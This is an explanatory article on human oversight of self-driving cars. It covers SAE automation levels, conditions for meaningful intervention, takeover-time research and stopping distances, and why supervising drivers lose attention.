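# Human oversight of self-driving cars when decisions are immediate and occupants are doing something else

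## What a person in a self-driving car is asked to oversee

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for at least part of a journey. Most such cars still rely on a person to correct them or to take over when the automation fails, an arrangement usually called human oversight. This is difficult on the road because a failure may leave the person only seconds to respond, and they may be reading, texting or asleep. What the person has to do in those seconds depends on how the manufacturer has divided the driving between person and car, so one car can require constant attention on a road where another requires none.

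For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway in heavy morning traffic, with its automation switched on. Two vehicles have collided ahead, and a police officer is waving everyone towards the exit.

With partial automation (Level 2), the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver must watch the road throughout and is not guaranteed a warning. A Level 2 system cannot recognise some events, and an officer's arm signal may well be one of them. The driver has to notice the event, realise that the car is about to continue as before, and brake or steer at once.

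With conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may answer messages. When the car detects a situation it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in UN rules) to signal that the person must resume driving. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person puts the phone down, looks up, works out what is happening (why traffic is moving to the right, for example), and takes the wheel.

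With high automation (Level 4), the same person can be asleep. The car may offer to hand over the driving, but nobody has to accept. If nobody takes over, the car acts by itself to reduce danger, which is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Usually it slows to a stop, on the hard shoulder if it can get there.

### Who steers, who watches and who steps in

The level numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard written by an association of engineers and used by regulators and carmakers worldwide. It divides driving into three jobs, each of which can be done by a person or a system. The first is controlling the car's steering and speed from moment to moment. The second is watching the road and responding to what is there. The third is acting as the fallback when the automation breaks down or the car leaves the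 conditions it was built for.

| Level | Controlling the car | Watching the road | Acting as fallback | What the person may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Watch the road throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Person in the driver's seat | Look away, but resume driving when asked |
| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car | Anything a passenger may do, including sleep |

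At Level 0 the car handles neither steering nor speed for any sustained period, and at Level 1 it handles one or the other. Level 5 is Level 4 without limits on where and when the car can drive itself. Levels 1 to 4 apply only within certain operating conditions (the standard's term is "operational design domain"), which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the maker designed the system for. These conditions matter as much as the level. As SAE International notes, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and their task is far easier than Level 3 driving in mixed traffic and bad weather.

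The occupant's job is hardest to define at Level 3. The standard calls this person the fallback-ready user, someone who need not watch the road but must be able to resume driving on request. The user may take part in a non-driving activity, meaning anything other than driving or watching the road, as long as they will still notice a request. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having been listening for one. The user should also respond to some failures without being asked. If a front tyre bursts, for example, they should feel the car pull to one side and act, but they are not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror.

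The standard requires that this person get "sufficient time" to respond, but gives no figure beyond the several seconds already mentioned. It also doesn't guarantee that a Level 3 car will stop safely if the person never responds, which is what separates Level 3 from Level 4. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, and some will brake to a halt in their lane, but the definition guarantees neither.

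The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Someone who has dozed off in a Level 3 car is still, by definition, its fallback-ready user. A designer or investigator can therefore learn from the level which job the person was given, but not whether the person was doing it or could have done it.

Everyday language blurs the division further. The industry uses "Level 2+" for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, although the standard does not allow fractional or qualified levels, and a driver at "2+" has the same duty to watch the road as any other Level 2 driver. SAE International avoids the word "self-driving" because some people use it to mean that no driver is present and others to mean that the car is doing any part of the driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an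 online explanation of the standard for the general public, gives a more reliable rule of thumb, which is that if you are expected to pay attention, you are still driving. That rule helps only people who know which system is running. Because levels apply to features rather than whole cars, a single car can offer a Level 2 feature and a Level 3 feature on the same trip. This can cause mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about which automation is active and therefore about what they must do.

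### Four conditions for a meaningful intervention

A person can be assigned the fallback role without having a realistic chance of performing it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which covers high-risk AI systems in general, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight exists to reduce risk. They say a person can do this if and only if they are able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), are in charge of their own actions (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

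A person in a moving car can intervene meaningfully when they can tell that something is wrong, have time to act, have controls that work, and are able and willing to use them. This list merges two of the original four conditions into the last one and adds time. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening the other conditions. A person with a few seconds to react may not understand a warning, and a person with a fraction of a second may not manage to press the button. That approach works well enough for an admissions office, but on a motorway an alert and willing driver with working brakes can still hit a stationary car because it came into view too late. Listing time separately makes it easier to identify which condition failed.

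To recognize that something is wrong, the overseer has to see the road and also understand, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what state it is in and what an intervention would bring about. A Level 2 driver must infer all this from the traffic and the car's behavior. A Level 3 user receives a request to intervene, which shows that something is wrong but not necessarily what it is.

Whether a person has time to intervene depends on the time budget and the takeover time. The time budget runs from the takeover request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what its system can handle. The takeover time runs from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the person steers, brakes or otherwise takes control. The budget has to cover both the takeover time and the avoiding manoeuvre. Very short times do not rule out a real decision. Sterz and colleagues describe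 a worker who slams a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure somebody, and they count the act as self-controlled. They concede that one could also call it a mere jolt, in which case their definition would need adjusting. For drivers, the more practical worry is that a reflex helps only when the right response is obvious, such as braking hard, and not when they have to choose between two lanes.

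Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that don't work, such as a stop button that has come loose from its wiring. For Level 4 cars, the standard permits a design that delays a passenger's request to switch the automation off, or that gives passengers no means of taking over. The stated reason is to reduce crash risk. A passenger in such a car does not fail as an overseer, because the design has given that job to someone or something else.

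Being able to use the controls depends partly on bodily state, so alcohol or lack of sleep can take that ability away. It also depends on attention. Sterz and colleagues' example of lost self-control is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a task so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on their four conditions, recommends making the overseer's task stimulating, but this is hard to do when the task is to watch a car drive well. Automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it has worked well so far, undermines both this condition and the first one. Many cars therefore have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive and gives warnings if not. The driver must also be willing to act, and one who has seen the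 hazard may still want to finish a message first.

All four conditions have to hold at the same time, and each comes in degrees. Sterz and colleagues expressly leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting, and they describe the evidence on how well people oversee automated systems as mixed. The conditions are a list of things to examine, and the threshold for each has to come from measurements on drivers.

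On this account, a person is morally responsible for what happens if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. What participants felt is weak evidence of what they could have prevented, but it is relevant to any design that leaves a person formally in charge with nothing useful to do.

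### Meaningful human control

SAE International discourages the word "control" because engineers, lawyers and the public use it to mean different things. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), a group of philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology, give it another meaning. The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the debate over autonomous weapons, where people feared that a human operator might formally stay "in the loop" without being able to direct events. The Delft group applied the idea to cars. They argue that people and institutions should remain ultimately in control of driving in mixed traffic, and answerable for it, even when nobody is touching the wheel. They set two requirements for this kind of control.

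The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In the motorway example, the officer has a reason for sending traffic to the exit, and so do the lawmakers who gave the officer that authority. A car that follows the lane markings straight past the officer fails to track those reasons, even if it drives smoothly. Santoni de Sio and colleagues arrange the relevant reasons by proximity, from the immediate intentions of someone in the car to the broad goals of policymakers, which are more remote in time and place. They hold that society should decide case by case whose reasons take priority when they conflict, as when an occupant in a hurry wants to exceed the speed limit.

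Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that they may have to answer for its behaviour. Drivers are the obvious candidates but often poor ones. Heikoop and colleagues, in work from the same project, compared the skills that each level demands with those that drivers have and found a critical gap, chiefly around Level 3. A driver who lacks the required skills may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they could not control.

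The Delft group also has a method for scoring tracing. An assessor asks four questions about a system: how far anyone exerts operational control, how far a human is involved, how well that human understands and can use the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. For each question, the assessor marks every person who might qualify on a six-point scale and keeps the highest mark. The final score is the lowest of these four marks. If they are 5, 4, 2 and 4, the system scores 2, because high marks on the other questions can't make up for poor understanding of the system.

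The cap is sensible. Taking the highest mark from anyone in the chain is more doubtful when judging a particular car, because an engineer at the manufacturer can supply the mark for understanding while the occupant supplies the one for involvement. The system would then score well even if nobody on board knew its limits. The marks are combined this way because the theory is about meaningful human control as a property of a whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, which a driverless taxi could have while its passenger sleeps. The four conditions for a meaningful intervention, however, apply to one person at one moment. If an arrangement relies on the person in the driver's seat to prevent a crash, the conditions have to be met for that person at that moment, whatever the arrangement scores elsewhere.

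### What is on the road in late 2026

Most cars with automated driving features need a person to watch the road throughout. In China, 70 percent of new passenger cars sold since the start of 2026 have Level 2 systems, and more than 30 percent have the kind that follows a navigation route, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The Level 2 share was about 63 percent in the first seven months of 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers*. These figures count cars that have the equipment, whether or not drivers use it. Level 3 is rare. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported that its availability was very limited in April and that BMW and Mercedes-Benz were preparing to drop it from their revised flagship models. BMW's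 version had worked only in slow traffic on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, whereas the company's Level 2 assistant, which needs the driver's eyes on the road, allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Level 3 may become more common in China, where the carmaker Changan expects to mass-produce Level 3 cars in 2027 and a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 is due to take effect that July, according to IT之家's *中国科协名誉主席万钢：预期 2030 年 L3 级自动驾驶渗透率将超过 35%* (2026).

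A passenger in a Waymo driverless taxi, which runs at Level 4, has no part in the driving. When the car meets something it cannot resolve, it can turn to remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or answers while the car keeps doing the driving. Driverless taxis are growing fast from a small base. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, had about 3,000 cars in December 2025 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*) and roughly 4,000 by October 2026. It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, about 900 times Waymo's total. In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823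 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to regulator's data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Pony.ai and WeRide run paid services in China, and Tesla has started one in Austin.

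## Whether there is time to intervene

A few seconds may be plenty of time to intervene for someone who is already watching the road, but far too little for someone holding a phone. At 120 km/h, the car travels 33 metres during each second of delay.

### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h when it issues a takeover request, and its user is typing a message on a phone. The user has to notice the signal, put the phone down, look up, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They have to work out what is ahead and beside them, choose between braking and changing lanes, and act. After that, they still have to readjust to holding a lane and a speed.

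Drivers taking back control start to look up and reach for the wheel at roughly the same time. *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), a literature review for the British government, gives typical timings of less than a second until the first glance at the road, about 1.5 seconds until a foot is on the pedal, and 1.5 to 1.8 seconds until the hands touch the wheel. Drivers have therefore been looking at the road for only about a second when their hands reach the wheel, which is enough to see brake lights but hardly enough to check whether the next lane is free.

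For the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people each made eight motorway drives in a simulator, doing one of six activities or none until the car asked them to take over. Many of those using a phone kept using it as they began to drive. Their takeover times looked good because they had skipped putting the phone away. After the request, participants looked mostly at the road and the speedometer and rarely at the mirrors. The instruction to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe" probably contributed, because it left people to decide what a safe takeover was.

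Stable steering takes even longer to return. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a motorway simulator whose automation switched off either after six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. It tracked steering and lane position in five-second intervals over the next minute. Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds. Between 10 and 15 seconds, corrections rose sharply and the car wandered in its lane. Steering and lane position settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation switched off because drivers had looked away, their gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

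Drivers take forty seconds to drive smoothly again, but they could brake for an obstacle long before that. In an experiment that Kinnear and colleagues describe, the worst steering came earlier. On their first day, drivers strayed up to two metres from the lane centre, with the peak three seconds after taking over. By the fifth day, they strayed 0.5 to 0.8 metres. The two experiments differ on when steering is worst, but in both it is worst after the moment that most research records as the end of the takeover.

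Recordings from real roads show a similar pattern in braking. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping a lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off in 65.6 percent of cases. For 2,031 events in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if both vehicles kept their current speeds. In 78.5 percent of these events, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

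Part of this is mechanical, because brakes need time to remove a difference in speed, so the figures do not prove that drivers were confused. Some of the recordings come from volunteers who use openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and who may be keener on the technology than most people. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and most of those who braked or steered began doing so before they had full control, whereas someone who looks up from a book has more to catch up on.

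A car cannot easily detect whether the person is ready to take over. Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly related to a safe takeover, according to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. An earlier attempt they cite used physiological and other data to predict whether a driver's control in the first three seconds would be good or bad. It scored 64 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Sun and colleagues used a model that keeps updating its estimate of the driver's perception, sensitivity to approaching objects and delay. In tests with 41 people, it flagged more of the hazardous takeovers, and flagged them earlier, than versions that did not update.

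### How long people take

The largest body of evidence on takeover time is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Drivers used Level 2 automation or higher, with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Zhang and colleagues extracted 520 average takeover times. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across all experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information.

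Across 520 group averages, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation describes how groups differed, and individual takeover times vary more than that.

The comparisons within experiments show what lengthened or shortened the average:

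| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no activity* | +1.19 s |
| Visual activity with hands free, instead of no activity | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

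*Five or fewer experiments.*

Drivers with a larger time budget take over more slowly, even though they could act faster. They use the extra time to check their mirrors, shift in their seat or finish a sentence. Average takeover time was 3.95 seconds in low-urgency situations, 3.03 seconds in medium-urgency ones and 2.25 seconds when a collision was less than about eight seconds away. A car that gives more warning will therefore have slower takeovers, which may well be safer. Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low average takeover time as a design target.

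Their statistical model works on a logarithmic scale, so its effects multiply. In the baseline case, the situation is urgent, the car is at Level 3 or above, the request is audible, and the user is doing a visual activity with no device in hand and no other traffic to consider. The predicted mean take-over time is then 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20. A user holding a phone on a busy motorway would therefore take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds on average, about 50% longer than the baseline.

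Such averages look better than they should, partly because most experiments had the same people take over repeatedly, and practice saves about a second. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. On the other hand, only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and people who know that they cannot be hurt may feel less need to hurry, which would lengthen the averages. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot establish what time budget is safe.

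Takeovers take longer and vary widely when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitor the automation, then asked them to resume driving when nothing was wrong. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, and the newspaper readers were slower and less consistent. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, found that the lack of time pressure added a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the person was doing.

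Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the unhurried request on two English motorways, with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S. The median time to take over fell from 4.56 seconds in the simulator to 3.08 seconds on the road, and the longest from 25.75 to 15.41 seconds. Real traffic may not account for the difference, because the road group had taken extra driver training for insurance reasons and had a safety driver beside them. They could also take over by braking or steering, while the simulator group had to press a button on a screen. The same paper mentions that Google's professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average over 272 failures on public roads. Watching the automation was their job, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter will respond. A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025),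 notes that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, on which most of the research still relies.

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) did the most to show how time pressure affects the quality of drivers' responses. BMW employees rode in a simulator at 120 km/h while working on a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. A vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and just then the car signalled them to take over. One group had five seconds before impact and the other had seven. The researchers counted a response only once the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, which excluded accidental touches.

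Drivers given five seconds braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27. Those given seven braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65, so they spent roughly half of the extra time deciding and had the rest for the manoeuvre. Three people in the five-second group stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lane looked over their shoulder first, so the others could have hit a vehicle in their blind spot. The forces on the car were also two to three times as high as for people who met the same scene while driving manually, averaging 6.8 against 2.9 m/s² with five seconds and 5.7 against 1.8 m/s² with seven. The groups were small, and the difference in force between five and seven seconds was not statistically significant, but the experiment does show that distracted people given seven seconds still performed worse than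 those already driving.

### What the occupant was doing

Kinnear and colleagues report a study in which 49 drivers on a simulated commute could choose how to spend their free time. Eighty percent used a smartphone at some point in the week, and a quarter read something on paper. Some moved their seats back or swapped their driving glasses for reading glasses. These adjustments are sensible for someone who is no longer driving, but each adds a step to taking back control.

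Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, combined Level 3 experiments to find which properties of an activity delay takeover. They measured effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average takeover times divided by the standard deviation of individual times. If that standard deviation were one second, a *d* of 0.6 would mean a delay of 0.6 seconds.

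| Property of the activity | Effect on takeover time (*d*) |
| --- | --- |
| Doing something active instead of monitoring the car | 0.66 |
| Having to put something away | 0.63 |
| Needing the eyes | 0.33 |
| Making mental demands unlike those of driving | 0.10 |

The two largest effects overlap because many active pursuits involve holding something. Shi and Bengler explain the pattern through the psychology of task switching. A person listening to music can already be watching the traffic, so part of the switch may be over before the request comes, whereas a person playing Tetris cannot start until they look up. Tetris makes visual and spatial demands similar to those of driving, but this similarity helps little compared with having free hands and eyes.

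Similarity between the occupant's activity and driving still made a measurable difference in real cars. In *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation* (Shi, 2024), participants believed they were riding in an automated car while a second driver controlled it from the back. Those whose activity made demands closer to those of driving took over faster and stayed further from a collision. Shi cautions that such comparisons can only rank activities against each other and cannot show that any of them is suitable.

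Taking the phone out of the user's hand seems to be only a partial remedy for slow takeovers. Zhang and colleagues recommend a mounted display where a takeover might be urgent, and say drivers should not be permitted handheld activities in such cases. But in the Department for Transport's results, watching a film on a phone in a dashboard cradle significantly delayed people approaching roadworks, as did eating and doing a word search. Magazine readers were quicker and more consistent, apparently because a magazine is easy to drop. Even a participant who stops to put the lid back on a pen loses some of the time available to take over.

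The figure of 1.19 seconds for closed eyes comes from people who were awake, so it should not be used to estimate how long a sleeping driver takes to wake. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness because too few experiments had recorded it, but they give a sleeping driver as an example of the extreme delay that causes accidents without changing the average. A sleeping driver has to wake before any of the other steps can begin, and people are often slow and disoriented for some minutes after waking, which sleep researchers call sleep inertia. Level 3 does not allow sleep, but people will sleep anyway. In the week of simulated commutes, one driver slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday. The car therefore has to detect when the driver falls asleep or, if its design permits sleep, be able to finish the manoeuvre without the driver.

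### How much road a takeover uses

Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the lane and the car holds its speed until the person brakes. The distance needed is

distance = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* the takeover time and *a* the braking in metres per second squared. The first term is the road covered before the person acts, and the second is the braking distance. At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), with hard braking of 7 m/s², the second term is 79 metres. An average takeover of 2.7 seconds adds 90 metres, for a total of 169.

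| Takeover time | Distance needed at 60 km/h | Distance needed at 120 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 s | 65 m | 169 m |
| 7 s | 137 m | 313 m |
| 10 s | 187 m | 413 m |

If the car brakes half as hard, for example on a wet road, every figure in the right-hand column increases by 79 metres.

The time budget the car must provide is the distance divided by the speed, or the takeover time plus *v*/(2*a*). At 120 km/h, *v*/(2*a*) is 2.4 seconds, so a five-second budget in Gold and colleagues' experiment left at most 2.6 seconds for the takeover if the driver wanted to stop in the lane. That is slightly less than the 2.72-second mean across the 129 experiments. The drivers in Gold's experiment started braking at 2.06 seconds on average, so they could have stopped about 19 metres short of the crash.

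The car can only warn about what it has recognised, and as Gold and colleagues point out, sensor range limits the time a driver can have. A car at 120 km/h that recognises a stopped vehicle at 150 metres leaves 2.1 seconds for the takeover. At 200 metres it leaves 3.6 seconds, at 250 metres 5.1, and at 300 metres 6.6. None of these distances is enough for a seven-second takeover, let alone a ten-second one. Recognition requires the system to establish that the object is a stationary vehicle in the car's own lane, and by then the car may be much closer to it than when a sensor first registered something. A bend or a lorry in front can shorten the distance further, however good the sensor.

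The same formula gives a maximum speed for a given sensor. If the car recognises a stopped vehicle at 200 metres and the user may need ten seconds to respond, the car can travel at no more than about 64 km/h. With seven seconds, the maximum is 83 km/h. The first international rules for Level 3 cars, which gave users at least ten seconds, originally capped the speed at 60 km/h.

Slowing down as soon as the takeover request goes out greatly shortens the stopping distance. If the car does a good part of the braking itself, slowing gently at 2 m/s² during a seven-second takeover, and the person then brakes hard, the total stopping distance falls from 313 to about 211 metres.

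### Why the average user is the wrong one to design for

If a car gives its driver only the median takeover time, half of all takeovers will be late. Even if the time allowed is long enough for 99 percent of takeovers, 100,000 cars that each issue one takeover request a week would produce 1,000 late takeovers a week. Whether those end in crashes depends on what the car does until the driver takes over.

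In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to accommodate the full range of drivers' response times instead of the mean or median. His co-author Eriksson warns that if a routine handover uses a lead time taken from emergency research, such as seven seconds, a hurried driver may swerve or brake harshly when there is nothing to avoid.

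The slowest takeover times matter for design even when they come from people who had no reason to hurry. Urgency does shorten takeovers, and the driver who took 25.7 seconds might have managed in four with a crash ahead. But people decide how urgent a situation is before they understand it, and they won't hurry if the request sounds routine. The emergency experiments also have slow users, including people who never responded, whom the averages leave out. In the Department for Transport's study, some participants took longer than ten seconds, the minimum under the international rule, although many were trying to be quick.

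Longer warnings cannot cover everyone either. At 120 km/h, a car would have to recognise a stopped vehicle almost 600 metres away to give the slowest driver on the English motorways the 15.41 seconds they needed. For the slowest users, the car has to make time by slowing down or stopping on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and spread of takeover times rise together, so an activity that slows the average user, such as holding a phone, will probably slow the slowest users by more.

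### Decisions that are too fast for a handover

A car travelling at 120 km/h needs 79 metres to brake to a stop, so no driver can stop for an obstacle that appears closer than that. At slightly greater distances, stopping in time depends on whether the driver was paying attention. People who were already driving in Gold and colleagues' experiment responded after about 1.23 seconds (a figure from only a handful of drivers), so they could have stopped within 120 metres. If an obstacle appeared 130 metres ahead, they would stop just in time, but someone who took over after 2.7 seconds would hit it at about 85 km/h.

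The car therefore has to respond by itself when a vehicle cuts in, debris falls from a lorry, or the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary one. A takeover request in those cases would come too late for a person to prevent a crash. If a sensor fails or the lane markings run out, a handover may still work, provided the car can keep to its path and slow down while the person gets ready. A person can properly take over for a motorway exit or for roadworks marked on the car's map, because the request can come a minute or more ahead, which leaves time for the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues measured.

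At Level 2, the driver may get no request to take over, and can respond fast enough to a sudden hazard only while watching the road.

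## Why people stop watching a car that drives well

The better a Level 2 car drives, the harder it is for the driver to keep watching the road. Psychologists described this problem in radar operators, control room operators and pilots long before cars could steer themselves.

### The job that automation leaves over

The classic paper on this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators. She argued that designers consider people slow and unreliable, so they automate everything they know how to. They leave the operator with the other tasks, mostly checking that the automation works and taking over when it fails.

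Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over from the automation is also hard, because it requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators build up by running it. Failures tend to occur in abnormal situations, so an out-of-practice operator has to handle the hardest cases. Automation can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

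Loss of skill is less of a concern in cars, because most people with a Level 2 car still drive by hand often enough to stay in practice. But plant operators often have minutes to work out what has gone wrong, while a driver who looks away from the road for ten seconds may crash before looking back.

### Four ways of losing attention

Vigilance decline is the loss of sensitivity to rare signals during a long watch. Norman Mackworth, whose experiments Bainbridge relied on, asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank dial once a second for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, although they were trying to catch them all. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments that compared Level 2 with manual driving,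 reports a less consistent pattern in cars. In one road experiment with 71 drivers, reactions to a test signal slowed more quickly over the drive when the automation was on, but in another experiment reactions became faster.

Automation complacency is different, because the person could still spot a failure but checks less often. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They gave 24 people a simple flight simulation in which they kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand. An automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The routine caught a constant 87.5 or 56.25 percent of faults for some participants, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

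After about 20 minutes, the people using the routine whose reliability was constant were doing much worse than those using the one whose reliability changed. Overall, they caught about a third of the faults the routine missed, while the other group caught about four-fifths. The experimenters then gave 16 other people only the gauges to watch, and they did well whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So complacency, at least in this experiment, depended on having something else to do, with people moving their attention to the tasks they still had to do themselves.

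Checking a reliable car less often is sensible up to a point. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they check a system less often than its failures justify, not merely because they seldom check a reliable one. On the road, however, even rare failures justify nearly constant checking. A driver who glances up every ten seconds will miss most hazards that leave three seconds to respond, however reasonable the habit seems after months without a failure.

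A driver's mind can wander while their eyes stay on the road. Vasta and Biondi describe an experiment in which 30 drivers on real roads heard a series of identical sounds with an odd one mixed in. The drivers' brains responded less strongly to the sounds when Level 2 automation was on, although they rated their workload about the same. Researchers usually take a weaker response to mean that less attention is available for the surroundings. They cannot tell from it what a driver was thinking about, so it is indirect evidence of mind-wandering.

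Finally, a driver may choose to do something else. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers who find supervision boring look for stimulation, much as people pick up a phone at a red light. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user of partial automation recalls forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or taking a phone call, until the car beeped and switched the automation off.

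These causes can combine, but they call for different remedies. A rest break may restore vigilance, but it won't deter someone who reads messages because the car seems to manage unsupervised. A camera can detect that a driver is using a phone, but not that the driver is daydreaming.

### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Drivers can crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed into an obstacle while looking at it.

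*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes how those 76 drives worked. The participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. Beforehand, the experimenters explained that the system had limits, gave objects in the lane as an example, and told participants to steer or brake whenever necessary. Sixty of the 76 participants learned this in classroom training, and the other 16 from written instructions.

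The obstacle, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, first came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The leading vehicle hid it about three seconds later. When the leading vehicle swerved aside, the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning. A driver braking hard, at 7 m/s², could have started about 1.7 seconds after the obstacle reappeared and still stopped in time. The driver could also have steered round it.

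Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, but requiring drivers to keep their hands on it throughout did not change how soon they responded or how many crashed. Drivers showed surprise sooner at the inflatable car than at the bag, yet they steered no earlier and crashed about as often. Of those who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77 percent said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act themselves.

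A passenger who sees stopped traffic ahead doesn't grab the wheel, because they expect the driver to brake. Many of these participants seem to have behaved like passengers. A theory of driving that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues propose in *Great expectations* helps explain why. In their theory, the brain constantly predicts what will happen, and people act to reduce the gap between prediction and reality. A driver who expects the car to avoid an obstacle can see the obstacle without any such gap arising. The gap appears only when the car fails to slow down, and by then there may be no time left to act.

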